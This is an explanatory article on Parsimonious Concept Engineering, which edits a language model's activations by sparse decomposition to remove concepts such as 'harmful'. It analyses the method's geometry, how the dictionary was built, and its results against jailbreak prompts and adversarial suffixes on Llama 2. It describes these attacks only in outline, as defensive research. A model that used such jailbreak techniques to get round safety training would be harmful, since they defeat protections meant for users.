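# Parsimonious Concept Engineering (PaCE): removing concepts from a language model's activations by sparse decomposition

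## Concept directions and the difficulty of removing just one

Parsimonious Concept Engineering (PaCE) is a method for keeping unwanted content out of a language model's answers by editing the numbers that pass through the model while it runs, without changing its weights. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024) at the University of Pennsylvania and Johns Hopkins University presented it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. PaCE writes an internal state of the model as a sum of a few named concepts, such as "apple" and "harmful", deletes those that are undesirable for the task, and lets the model continue from what remains.

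If a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's activation space, one can remove the concept by subtracting that direction. But the directions of different concepts overlap, so subtracting one tends to remove part of other concepts with nearby directions.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and sends it through a stack of layers. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) describe the standard picture in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*: each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector, and the model decodes the final vector into a prediction of the next token. The vector that one layer passes to the next is called an activation, written z. An activation has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model,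 and 5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, one of the two models that Luo and colleagues edited.

Single coordinates of such a vector rarely mean anything a person could name. Directions are more promising, and the first evidence for them came from word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. In many embeddings, "man" minus "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, computed the differences for ten gendered pairs, such as she–he and daughter–son, in an embedding trained on Google News. The differences were not parallel, but a single direction accounted for most of the variation among them, so the "gender direction" is a summary of noisy examples. Analogy arithmetic is also less dependable than the king-and-queen case suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026)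 note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a widely used embedding, scored 75% on one set of analogies and under 30% on a larger set.

In language models, sentiment is probably the best-studied case. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, collected activations on positive and negative adjectives and computed a sentiment direction by five methods, the simplest being to subtract the average negative activation from the average positive one. In the first layer of a small GPT-2 model, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 (1 means parallel), compared with 0.02 or less for a random direction. To test whether a model uses the direction, they erased it while the model classified film reviews, and 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy disappeared. This is much better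 evidence of use than a classifier that can detect sentiment in the activations, since a model may carry information it never uses.

Andy Zou and colleagues, in *Representation Engineering* (2023), looked for directions that represent truthfulness and honesty. One of their tests used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model got 31.0% right when they scored answers by the probability the model gave them. When they instead scored answers by how far the activations lay along a truthfulness direction, accuracy rose to 55.0–58.9%, depending on which examples they used to find the direction.

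Researchers have since found directions for refusal and for behavioural tendencies, according to *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), which studies emotion directions in open models. But some models arrange days of the week in a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition lie along a spiral. These counterexamples, listed by Lee and colleagues, refute the strong claim that every feature is a direction. The weak claim that some features are directions is almost impossible to refute, and Lee and colleagues want anyone making it to name the model, layer, feature and data. PaCE depends on a claim between these two, that thousands of ordinary English words each have a usable direction in the layers it edits, and good evidence for a concept like "sentiment" doesn't establish this for a word like "township".

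### Subtracting a fixed amount

Take v to be a concept direction, scaled to length 1. The simplest way to weaken the concept is vector addition with a negative sign:

z → z − c·v

where c is a positive number that the user picks. Turner and colleagues made a popular version of this. They run the model on two contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", take the difference between the activations, multiply it by a coefficient and add it while the model processes a new prompt.

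Luo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a red apple, and small numbers make it concrete. Suppose activations have only two dimensions, with red = (1, 0) and apple = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1. They are not perpendicular: their dot product is 0.6, which is reasonable given how often apples are red. An activation for "red apple" might be

z = 2 red + 3 apple = (3.8, 2.4).

The goal is to remove red and keep the apple, which should leave 3 apple = (1.8, 2.4). Vector addition gives (3.8 − c, 2.4), which is right only if c = 2. Another prompt might produce 5 red + 3 apple, and then c = 2 leaves 3 red. For an apple with no red, c = 2 changes the activation to 3 apple − 2 red.

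Luo and colleagues object to vector addition because the right coefficient c depends on both the prompt and the concept, so one must either tune it every time, which is laborious, or fix it and accept that it will often be wrong. As evidence they cite the worked examples of Turner and colleagues, where the coefficients differ markedly, ranging from +1 to +15 in the current version. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the examples vary the concept, the layer and the prompt all at once. Turner and colleagues also don't rescale their vectors to a common length, so a coefficient of 15 on one vector doesn't necessarily push harder than a coefficient of 1 on another. They also write that users don't need to search for new settings each time, because good settings are "stable" in practice.

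Later work mostly favours the objection. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that, in a simplified model, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as c grows. The position of the peak changes with the context, which suggests choosing c separately for each prompt. The proof assumes that each concept is a separate set of tokens and that a context contains only one concept, so it doesn't supply a value of c for a real model. Their experiments on eleven language models do agree with the pattern, however. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared steering with prompting. They found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, and that popular steering methods fail to reproduce this variation. They beat existing steering methods on three benchmarks by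 estimating a separate coefficient for each token from the activations, so the best c seems to vary even within one piece of text.

### Projecting the concept out

Orthogonal projection does away with c. It measures how far z extends along v, which is the dot product z·v, and subtracts exactly that much:

z → z − (z·v)v

The result is perpendicular to v. Bolukbasi and colleagues used this operation to remove gender from the vectors of words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", while keeping it in the vectors of words like "mother". Zou and colleagues later included the same operation among their methods for editing activations.

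In the example, z·red is 3.8, so projection gives (0, 2.4), which equals 3 apple − 1.8 red. Projection should have removed only the 2 units of red, but it also removed 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, the part of 3 apple that lies along "red". It also changes an apple with no red in it, from (1.8, 2.4) to (0, 2.4). This is Luo and colleagues' second objection. Projection is harmless if the directions of different concepts are perpendicular, but they often are not.

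The size of this effect depends on how much the directions overlap. If two unit directions have dot product ρ, projecting out one removes a fraction ρ² of the other's extent along its own direction. For red and apple, that is 36%, from 3 down to 1.92. With ρ = 0.1, it would be 1%. Lee and colleagues note that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. In 5,120 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of only about 0.014. Projecting out "harmful" should therefore remove almost nothing from an unrelated concept like "laptop". The damage falls on related concepts, and it can add up if the activation contains many of them.

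Related concepts can overlap a great deal. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a collection of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties appear almost exclusively on men. The directions computed for "beard" and "necktie" nearly coincide, and steering an image generator towards neckties also produces moustaches. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that pushing a language model towards positive sentiment also makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. It also notes that some overlap may belong to the concepts themselves, since toxic text is usually negative in tone. It isn't obvious, then, what removing toxicity alone would mean.

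*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) measured the side effects of steering more systematically, using directions that small neural networks had learned from activations. Even with the best of these networks, steering along one direction changed many unrelated concepts, although a few concepts did respond in isolation. Checks based on correlation alone had not revealed these side effects. Any purely geometric fix, including PaCE, therefore calls for caution, because an edit that seems to isolate one concept in the activations can still have side effects in the text.

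### Decomposing before deleting

The alternative is to work out first how much of each concept the activation contains. For the red apple, this means finding a and b such that

a(1, 0) + b(0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 2.4).

The second coordinate gives 0.8b = 2.4, so b = 3. The first then gives a + 1.8 = 3.8, so a = 2. Deleting the red term leaves exactly 3 apple. This operation, called oblique projection, removes one concept's share of an activation after accounting for the shares of the others, which need not be perpendicular to it.

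The table compares the three operations on activations with different amounts of red.

| Activation | Subtract 2 red | Orthogonal projection | Oblique projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 red + 3 apple | 3 apple | 3 apple − 1.8 red | 3 apple |
| 5 red + 3 apple | 3 apple + 3 red | 3 apple − 1.8 red | 3 apple |
| 3 apple | 3 apple − 2 red | 3 apple − 1.8 red | 3 apple |

All three operations move the activation along the red direction and differ only in how far they move it. Vector addition moves it a fixed distance, orthogonal projection moves it until it is perpendicular to red, and oblique projection moves it until it lies on the line through apple. One can therefore think of oblique projection as computing the right c for each activation.

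Luo and colleagues show that the two older methods are special cases of decomposition. If red is the only direction available, the multiple of red that best fits z is 3.8, and subtracting it is orthogonal projection. Adding a penalty of λ times the square of the coefficient changes the best multiple to 3.8/(1 + λ). This equals 2 when λ = 0.9, but a different activation would need a different λ, so the tuning problem remains.

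Whether 3 apple is the right answer depends on what "removing red" means. Oblique projection succeeds if the goal is to delete what the word "red" contributed and leave apples as they were. However, the vector (1.8, 2.4) still extends 1.8 along red, so a classifier that measures redness by the dot product would still detect some. Oblique projection therefore falls short of the goal of linear concept erasure, a rival approach in which no linear classifier should be able to find red.

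Even by that second standard, oblique projection works only under two conditions. First, the dictionary, the collection of directions used for the decomposition, must contain the other concepts present in the activation. Suppose it contains banana = (0, 1) instead of apple. The decomposition is then 3.8 red + 2.4 banana, and deleting red gives (0, 2.4), the same wrong answer as orthogonal projection. PaCE therefore uses a dictionary of thousands of concepts.

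The second condition is that the directions are linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the dictionary is a weighted sum of the others. A dictionary containing red, apple and banana fails this condition, because apple = 0.6 red + 0.8 banana. Both 2 red + 3 apple and 3.8 red + 2.4 banana then equal z exactly, as do infinitely many mixtures of the two, and each gives a different amount of red to delete.

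Directions that are only nearly dependent cause a milder form of the same trouble. For two unit directions with dot product ρ, the amount of red in z is

a = (z·red − ρ(z·apple)) / (1 − ρ²).

When ρ = 0.6, the denominator is 0.64 and the answer is stable. When ρ = 0.99, an overlap that "beard" and "necktie" might have, the denominator is about 0.02, so dividing by it multiplies a small error in either dot product by about 50.

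The two conditions are hard to satisfy together, since the first calls for more directions and the second limits how many there can be. In two dimensions, for example, three directions are never linearly independent. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) uses the case of three concepts in two dimensions to argue that changing one concept must disturb the others.

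The dictionary in PaCE's experiments holds 10,000 concept directions, but a layer of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 has only 5,120 dimensions, so at most 5,120 of the directions can be independent. The dictionary is probably much more redundant than that. When Luo and colleagues joined each concept's directions from 19 layers into one vector of 97,280 numbers, 1,712 dimensions were enough to retain 95% of the total squared length of all 10,000 vectors. An activation therefore has infinitely many equally good decompositions over this dictionary, and they can assign quite different amounts to a concept such as "harmful".

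## How PaCE builds its dictionary, decomposes an activation and deletes concepts

PaCE uses sparse coding to choose among these decompositions. It penalises large weights, which favours decompositions that use few atoms. Sparse dictionary learning usually learns both the weights and the atoms from data (*Priors in Time*, 2025). Luo and colleagues instead fix the atoms in advance, one per English word, so every atom already has a name. Another language model can then use these names to choose which atoms to delete.

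### From words to directions

The atoms come from the 40,000 most frequent words of the Brown Corpus, a collection of American texts printed in 1961. For each word, GPT-4 wrote about 30 one-sentence scenarios, using facts retrieved from Wikipedia. One scenario for "trust" is lending your favourite book to a friend. The resulting dataset, PaCE-1M, has more than 1.2 million sentences. The experiments use only the 10,000 most frequent words.

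A word list from 1961 lacks some terms that matter for safety. It includes "Autocoder", an early IBM programming language, but not "malware" or "phishing", which nobody had coined yet. The public repository contains the scenarios and a short script that prints them, but not the decomposition code, so anyone who wants to use PaCE has to compute the directions and write the rest of the code.

Luo and colleagues turn a word into a direction by first placing each of its scenarios in a template that names the word, gives the scenario and ends with "Answer:". They run the model on this text and record the activation at the last token in every layer. From each activation they subtract the activations for other words' scenarios, and they scale each difference to length 1. With 30 scenarios per word, each word has about 36 million possible differences, so in practice one takes a sample. The word's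 direction in that layer is the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most.

This recipe comes from *Representation Engineering*, but the direction of greatest variation may not be the right one. Im and Li (2025) give a counterexample in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. If every difference between a positive and a negative example is the same vector, the average difference recovers that vector exactly, but the first principal component doesn't exist because nothing varies. *Representation Engineering* avoids this for "functions" such as honesty by flipping the sign of every other difference, which makes the shared part the main source of variation. The formula that Luo and colleagues give doesn't include this flip.

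Im and Li also compared the two choices on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using questions with two possible answers. Steering with the average difference scored higher than steering with the first principal component on all seven behaviours they tested, including refusal, where the scores were 90% and 64%. However, *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that principal components of differences steered best in its main comparison, so the ranking probably depends on the task and on where in the text one records the activations.

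Neither comparison covered the thousands of directions for ordinary words. The best evidence for those directions is that they group by meaning. When Luo and colleagues sorted the 10,000 directions into 200 clusters, one cluster contained wages, salaries and profits, and another contained horses, snakes and elephants. A few words seem misplaced, such as "piston" with kings and captains, and "perfume" with wine and whisky. The clusters show that the directions carry information about the words. But the template includes the word itself, so similar words might produce similar directions even if the scenarios contributed little. Clustering also can't show that the model uses these directions when it processes normal text.

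### Choosing what to remove

For each new task, GPT-4 acts as the partitioner, scoring each word between −1 and 1 using its scenarios and a short description of the task. Luo and colleagues put four worked examples in the instructions. For detecting harmful or toxic concepts, "evil" scores 0.97 and "kind" −0.84. For detecting concepts that make a model unfair, "bias" scores 0.97 and "fair" −0.98. PaCE marks the 50 highest-scoring words for removal and treats the rest of the dictionary as benign. The dictionary's directions stay the same across tasks.

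A high score means that a word is relevant to detecting harm, but removing the concept may not make the model behave better. A model presumably needs some representation of harm to recognise a request it should refuse. The cutoff at 50 is also arbitrary, since the 51st word stays whatever its score. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that people from different cultures may dispute GPT-4's judgements.

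A word's direction can also fail to match the word's meaning. The published scenarios for "harm" include scratching someone's car while parking, spilling coffee on a coworker's documents and forgetting to water a friend's plants. A direction computed from these may reflect carelessness more than malice. GPT-4 is given the scenarios when it scores the word, so it could in principle detect the mismatch, but the worked examples contain no instruction to look for it.

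### Decomposing and deleting

When a prompt arrives, PaCE edits the activation at 19 successive layers, from the 29th-last to the 11th-last. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 40 layers, these are layers 12 to 30. Each layer has its own dictionary D, and PaCE looks for the weights c that minimise

½‖z − Dc‖² + α(τ Σ|cᵢ| + ((1 − τ)/2) Σcᵢ²)

where Dc is the weighted sum of atoms c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … . The first term is half the squared error of the reconstruction. The rest is the elastic net penalty, in which α sets the overall strength and τ the balance between absolute values and squares. Luo and colleagues use α = 0.05 and τ = 0.95, so the penalty is 0.0475 times the sum of the absolute weights plus 0.00125 times the sum of their squares.

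The absolute values push most weights to exactly zero. The squares spread weight across similar atoms and guarantee a single best set of weights. PaCE finds these weights with the algorithm from *Oracle Based Active Set Algorithm for Scalable Elastic Net Subspace Clustering* (You, Li and colleagues, 2016). They proved that an atom gets a nonzero weight only if its dot product with the residual, z − Dc, exceeds a threshold, which is ατ = 0.0475 with PaCE's settings. The algorithm therefore solves the problem for a small set of atoms, computes the residual, adds atoms that exceed the threshold, drops those that don't, and repeats. Each change of the set lowers the objective, so no set can come up twice and the search must end at the optimum.

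The edit itself has three steps:

1. Compute the weights c and the residual r = z − Dc.
2. Set the weights of the marked concepts to zero, which gives c′.
3. Rebuild the activation as z′ = Dc′ + r and pass it to the next layer.

Sparse coding for removing noise would normally throw the residual away. Luo and colleagues keep it because it may hold useful information that the dictionary lacks, such as grammar. If one substitutes r = z − Dc into the third step, all the benign terms cancel:

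z′ = z − Σ cᵢvᵢ, summed over the marked concepts only.

So the 9,950 benign atoms never appear in the edit. They matter because they compete with the marked atoms for weight during the decomposition.

Keeping the residual also keeps any undesirable content in it. This is a small concern for concepts in the dictionary, because the result of You and colleagues implies that the dot product of the residual with an atom of weight c is at most 0.0475 + 0.0025|c|. Content that the atoms express poorly is a bigger concern. Most of the atoms' squared length fits into far fewer dimensions than a layer has, so PaCE can do little about harmful content in the many dimensions that the dictionary barely reaches.

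Another difficulty is that a principal component has no fixed sign: v and −v are equally valid. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, compares how far positive and negative examples extend along v on average, and flips v if the negative ones extend further. Luo and colleagues mention the ambiguity but don't describe a correction. Flipping v also flips its weight and leaves the product cv unchanged, but the sign still matters because PaCE deletes a marked term whether the activation points towards the concept or away from it. If an activation contains −2 harmful, perhaps because the model is about to refuse, deleting that term adds 2 harmful. Knowing the signs would allow PaCE to leave such terms alone, but the published algorithm sets every marked weight to zero.

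PaCE computes the decomposition's weights when the model is about to produce the first token of its answer, and reuses them for all later tokens. At each layer it therefore subtracts the same vector throughout the answer, so in practice PaCE is vector addition with a steering vector fitted to each prompt.

This addresses the complaint that vector addition needs a new coefficient for every prompt, but not the variation from token to token that Heyman and Vandeputte measured. In one of the jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) that Luo and colleagues print, the user asks for an "aligned" answer followed by an "unaligned" one. PaCE fixes its vector before the model writes either answer. The second answer was still harmless, so a fixed vector can be enough, but it can't adjust to harmful content that develops as the model writes.

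### Which atoms the penalty prefers

The penalty works well in the red-apple example. With red = (1, 0), apple = (0.6, 0.8) and banana = (0, 1), the activation z = (3.8, 2.4) equals both 2 red + 3 apple and 3.8 red + 2.4 banana. The absolute weights add up to 5 in the first case and 6.2 in the second. No other exact mixture of the three has a sum below 5, so minimizing the sum gives the intended answer, 2 red + 3 apple.

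Now replace banana with cherry = (0.8, 0.6). Every exact decomposition has the form

(2 − 0.35k) red + (3 − 0.75k) apple + k cherry.

The absolute weights add up to 5 − 0.1k for k between 0 and 4, and their sum rises outside that range. The minimum is therefore at k = 4, which gives 0.6 red + 4 cherry with a sum of 4.6. Deleting red now removes 0.6 instead of 2. Most of the redness has moved into "cherry", a benign atom, so it stays in the activation.

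The penalty prefers cherry because cherry points almost exactly along z, so it explains most of the activation by itself. Whether the prompt mentioned cherries doesn't come into it. The full elastic net with PaCE's settings is a little less extreme, since the squared terms discourage putting so much weight on one atom:

| Dictionary | Exact fit with smallest absolute sum | PaCE's settings |
|---|---|---|
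| red, apple | 2 red + 3 apple | 1.97 red + 2.96 apple |
| red, apple, banana | 2 red + 3 apple | 1.97 red + 2.96 apple |
| red, apple, cherry | 0.6 red + 4 cherry | 0.97 red + 0.83 apple + 2.86 cherry |

Even so, PaCE would remove only about half of the red. The result also depends on the length of z. You et al. analyse vectors of length 1. With the same settings, rescaling z to length 1 before the decomposition and scaling the answer back afterwards gives 0.50 red + 3.86 cherry and no apple.

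Marking more concepts can remove benign content. If GPT-4 marked cherry as well as red, deleting both from 0.6 red + 4 cherry would leave nothing, although the activation was for an apple. Removing 50 concepts makes PaCE more likely to catch harmful content that has moved to a neighbouring atom, but also more likely to remove benign content explained by a marked atom.

By the results of You et al., a new atom changes the weights exactly when its dot product with the current residual exceeds the threshold. Starting from red and apple, the dot product is about 0.03 for banana and 0.06 for cherry, and the threshold is 0.0475, so only cherry changes the weights. A bigger dictionary supplies missing concepts, as PaCE needs, but each new atom may also change the weights as cherry does. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) points out that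 the standard guarantees that sparse coding recovers the true weights require nearly uncorrelated atoms, and that concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness may be correlated by nature. The elastic net gives PaCE a unique decomposition, but these guarantees probably don't cover a dictionary of English words, so that decomposition may not be the true one.

### Are the older methods special cases?

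Luo and colleagues correctly prove that orthogonal projection is a special case of their procedure, in which the dictionary contains only the undesirable directions and there is no penalty. z is the sum of a part that these directions can express and a part perpendicular to all of them. The weights don't affect the perpendicular part, and the best weights reproduce the other part exactly. Subtracting Dc therefore leaves the perpendicular part, which is the orthogonal projection. This works even if the directions are linearly dependent, because every choice of best weights gives the same sum Dc.

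Their claim that vector addition is another special case is only true for one activation at a time. Here the dictionary contains a single direction v, and the penalty is λc². The objective expands to

‖z‖² − 2(z·v)c + (1 + λ)c²

which is smallest at c = (z·v)/(1 + λ). The amount subtracted is proportional to z·v, so it depends on the input, unlike the fixed step of vector addition. The λ = 0.9 that suits 2 red + 3 apple subtracts 3.58 red from 5 red + 3 apple and 0.95 from 3 apple. To subtract 2 from these as well, λ would have to be 2.4 and −0.1, and a negative λ rewards large weights instead of penalising them. If z·v is negative, the procedure adds v. What a fixed λ gives is a weakened orthogonal projection.

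The main text of the paper says that setting λ to the coefficient of vector addition recovers vector addition. This is a mistake, since λ = 2 would subtract 3.8/3 ≈ 1.27 from the first activation instead of 2. The proposition in the appendix states instead that a suitable λ can produce a step of any positive size, which holds for a given z with z·v ≠ 0. The error doesn't affect how PaCE runs, because PaCE uses neither special case.

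### Words with more than one meaning

Each word has one direction, even if it has several meanings. Which meaning the direction represents depends on the scenarios GPT-4 wrote for the word. In the clusters, "snake" and "anaconda" are among the animals, but "python" is with computers and circuits, so its scenarios were probably about the programming language.

Words with both a harmful and a harmless meaning are difficult for a safety method. Luo and colleagues discuss "kill" in the phrase "killing time". They argue that a large dictionary also contains less ambiguous words, such as "murder" for the harmful meaning and "spend" for the harmless one. If the model represents the phrase correctly, its activation should be closer to "spend" and "time" than to "kill". Sparse coding looks for a few atoms that fit the activation well, so it should select those two and give "kill" little or no weight.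 PaCE would then delete almost nothing, even if "kill" is marked as undesirable.

This is plausible when the context settles the meaning, since PaCE decomposes the activation without using the words of the prompt. But Luo and colleagues don't test it directly by showing the weights for such a phrase. The evidence they cite is that PaCE does better than the older methods on general measures of language quality, which could have other causes. The cherry example also shows that the atoms with the smallest total weight needn't be the ones a person would choose. If the direction for "kill" lies between its two meanings, it could account for an activation that contains a little of both with a small total weight, and PaCE would then delete the harmless part along with the harmful part.

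Luo and colleagues suggest that several vectors, or a low-dimensional subspace, might represent a concept better than a single vector. Later steering work has moved in this direction. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) sorts activations into clusters and computes separate steering vectors between them, so the edit depends on which clusters the current activation is near. The equivalent in PaCE would be a separate atom for each meaning of "kill", with GPT-4 scoring each atom on scenarios for that meaning.

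## What the experiments found, and what PaCE costs in capability and time

Luo and colleagues tested PaCE on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. On jailbreak prompts, PaCE beat three simpler methods by an average of about 7 points on the smaller model and 27 on the larger one. But PaCE removed 50 concepts in this test while two of those methods removed one, which may explain much of the gap.

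### Jailbreaks

The main test uses SafeEdit, a 2024 collection of harmful questions embedded in jailbreak prompts. It has nine categories, including illegal activities, offensiveness and physical harm, and comes with a classifier that rates each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Luo and colleagues kept only the prompts on which the unmodified model scored below 0.5. They compared PaCE with prompting, vector addition and orthogonal projection. Prompting lists the undesirable concepts and tells the model to avoid them, while the other two methods remove the single concept "harmful".

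The table shows averages over the nine categories, next to results on AdvBench, a second set of attacks.

| Method | SafeEdit, 7B | SafeEdit, 13B | AdvBench, 7B | AdvBench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 15.0 | 16.6 | 11.7 | 18.0 |
| Prompting | 64.8 | 58.7 | 91.9 | 93.9 |
| Vector addition | 59.2 | 69.9 | 94.5 | 95.3 |
| Orthogonal projection | 58.9 | 62.1 | 92.8 | 96.7 |
| PaCE | 72.0 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 99.2 |

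On the 13B model, PaCE scored highest in every SafeEdit category, with no score below 90.8. On the 7B model, it trailed another method in three categories. It scored 69.6 on political sensitivity, where prompting scored 82.5, and 58.2 on ethics and morality, just behind vector addition at 59.0. On pornography it scored 46.2, the lowest of the four methods, while vector addition scored 58.9. Two of these gaps are about 13 points, though Luo and colleagues call the gaps relatively small.

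The SafeEdit figures, such as 96.5, seem to be average classifier scores rather than percentages of safe answers. If they were percentages, the unmodified models would score 0, because the test includes only prompts on which they failed.

If the model's answers vary from run to run, this selection also makes even a useless method seem to improve on the unmodified model, because some prompts that got an unsafe answer the first time would get a safe one the second time. Comparisons between the four methods don't have this problem, since all four were tested on the same prompts. The selection also leaves out every prompt that the unmodified model answered safely, so the test can't reveal cases in which PaCE makes a safe answer unsafe.

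PaCE did much better on the larger model. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because a larger model has a more structured activation space. But they also counted layers from the end, so the edit starts at layer 4 of 32 in the 7B model and at layer 12 of 40 in the 13B model. They didn't test whether this difference affected the results.

Automatic classifiers can also label broken text as safe. Dong, Tang and colleagues edited the weights of several models to make them safer and tested them on 50 SafeEdit items (*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, 2026). One editing method removed most unsafe answers but also produced severe repetition, such as a single word over and over, which safety classifiers typically don't detect.

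PaCE probably doesn't owe its scores to repetitive text. Luo and colleagues also measured fluency with a score based on short word sequences, which normally falls when text repeats itself. PaCE scored 8.07 on the 7B model and 7.52 on the 13B model, compared with 7.70 and 7.66 for the unmodified models. Vector addition scored 6.58 on the 7B model, so repetition seems more likely to have affected its results.

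A coherent answer can still be useless, however. In the example that Luo and colleagues print in full, the user asks for strategies for influencing public opinion, and the second part of PaCE's answer is advice on staying balanced and avoiding stereotypes. They count this as following the instructions. That part keeps the requested format but doesn't do what the user asked, and none of their measures would detect this failure.

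AdvBench pairs harmful requests with a suffix, a string of text that an algorithm has optimised to make the model comply. All four methods stopped most of these attacks, and PaCE led by only 2 points. Luo and colleagues think the suffixes express simple malicious concepts, whereas role-play jailbreaks mix many concepts, so proper decomposition helps more against them. Another possible explanation is that a suffix tuned so closely to one model stops working after almost any change to the prompt or the activations. Even prompting, which only adds text, reached 91.9 on the 7B model.

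### Biographies and sentiment

Luo and colleagues tested factual accuracy with FActScore, which splits biographies written by a model into short claims and measures the share that are correct. They used PaCE to remove the 50 concepts that GPT-4 rated as most related to hallucination. On FActScore's two subsets, accuracy rose from 18.4% to 27.7% and from 15.4% to 30.8% for the 7B model, and from 44.1% to 64.8% and from 41.8% to 76.4% for the 13B model. PaCE was the best method in all of these cases except the first, where prompting reached 28.6%.

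A model can raise its accuracy by making fewer claims. Prompting had this effect on the 13B model, cutting its claims in the first subset from 39.6 to 24.5. PaCE increased the number of claims in all four cases. For the 13B model on the second subset, the number rose from 38.5 to 55.1. If these are averages per biography, the number of correct claims rose from about 16 to 42. That gain is surprisingly large for a method that can't add facts to the model, and would be worth checking independently.

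The comparison with the two older steering methods is weak here because they removed only the concept "fabrication", whose published scenarios include forging a signature and inventing an excuse for missing work. A direction for deliberate deceit may have little to do with unintentional errors about someone's life, and vector addition along it lowered accuracy in all four cases.

The sentiment experiment used HolisticBias, whose prompts mention groups defined by gender, occupation or nationality, and a classifier that scored how far the answers avoided negative sentiment. PaCE had the best score for each kind of group on both models. It raised the average from 59.0 to 71.9 on the 7B model and from 59.5 to 69.1 on the 13B model. Orthogonal projection came second, with averages of 63.4 and 65.4. A warmer tone towards everyone would also raise these scores, so they don't show that the model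 treats groups more equally.

### Capability

MMLU is an exam of four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. Luo and colleagues ran it with the jailbreak-defense edits switched on.

| Method | MMLU, 7B (%) | MMLU, 13B (%) | Seconds per answer, 7B | Seconds per answer, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 43.4 | 54.9 | 12.4 | 20.7 |
| Prompting | 15.4 | 52.1 | – | – |
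| Vector addition | 29.0 | 51.6 | 16.3 | 29.1 |
| Orthogonal projection | 34.1 | 52.9 | 143.7 | 221.6 |
| PaCE | 37.1 | 54.1 | 44.8 | 50.3 |

PaCE lowered scores the least of the three activation methods on both models. The 13B model lost less than one point, and the 7B model lost 6.3. Guessing scores 25% on this test, and the 7B model fell from 18.4 points above that to 12.1, so it lost about a third of the knowledge the test can measure.

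Exam questions are harmless, so with an ideal decomposition PaCE would remove almost nothing from them. The drop on the 7B model is direct evidence that PaCE also removes useful content, as the cherry example suggested it might. Some questions about medicine or law may contain concepts like "harm", but the model would need those concepts to answer them.

With prompting, the 7B model scored 15.4%, well below the roughly 25% it would get by guessing, so it probably often refused or failed to answer in the required form. A long list of forbidden concepts next to an exam question might well confuse a small model. Prompting is therefore a poor baseline for comparing capability on the 7B model, although the larger model handled the same kind of instruction.

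### Time

With PaCE, answers take 3.6 times as long to generate on the 7B model and 2.4 times as long on the 13B model. Some of the added time comes from longer answers. Dividing the time per answer by the time per token suggests that answers from the 7B model are about 376 tokens long with PaCE and 302 without it.

The decomposition explains only part of the remaining time. It takes 0.411 seconds, or about 8 seconds if that figure is for one layer and PaCE repeats it in all 19. After the first token, PaCE only has to subtract a fixed vector in each layer, as vector addition does. Vector addition takes 16.3 seconds per answer on the 7B model, so PaCE should take about 24 seconds, but it takes 44.8.

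The extra time grows with the size of the dictionary. On the 13B model, answers took about 21 seconds with the smallest dictionary and 50.3 with 10,000 atoms. This may be because the code rebuilds the whole weighted sum of atoms at every token, which would be unnecessary since the benign terms cancel. Vector addition took 29.1 seconds on the same model, longer than PaCE with the smallest dictionary. A fixed subtraction shouldn't be slower than a decomposition followed by a fixed subtraction, so the timings probably reflect how well each method was programmed.

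Orthogonal projection raised the time per token from 0.041 to 0.514 seconds, which is even stranger. Projecting out one direction takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations per layer in the 7B model, or 300,000 over 19 layers, while the model itself needs roughly 14 billion per token. Even a wasteful version that multiplied each activation by a full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would add only about 5% to the model's arithmetic. Something other than the arithmetic must be slow, such as moving data between processors, but Luo and colleagues don't explain it.

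They nevertheless present PaCE as about three times faster than orthogonal projection. Timings from image models suggest the opposite. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026), a concept decomposition that needs only one matrix multiplication added no significant delay to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A method that solves a sparse coding problem for each image was substantially slower. A competent implementation of orthogonal projection would almost certainly be faster than PaCE.

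### Where the safety gain comes from

Luo and colleagues also built PaCE up in stages on the 7B model and measured safety at each stage.

| Dictionary | Concepts removed | Safety | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 emotions | "disgust" | 50.2 | 7.26 |
| 10,000 words | "harmful" | 57.6 | 7.58 |
| 10,000 words | 27 from one cluster, chosen by hand | 62.3 | 7.63 |
| 10,000 words | GPT-4's top 10 | 65.1 | 7.70 |
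| 10,000 words | GPT-4's top 50 | 76.5 | 8.07 |

The last row describes the full method, which scored 72.0 in the main experiment and in two other ablations. The averaging may differ between experiments, so gaps of four or five points between them may not mean much.

The second row is the fairest comparison with the older methods, since all three methods remove only the concept "harmful". PaCE scores 57.6, vector addition 59.2 and orthogonal projection 58.9. On this test, decomposing the activation over 10,000 concepts doesn't by itself make the model safer than a plain projection does. It might still do less damage to the model's abilities, but Luo and colleagues don't give MMLU results for this stage.

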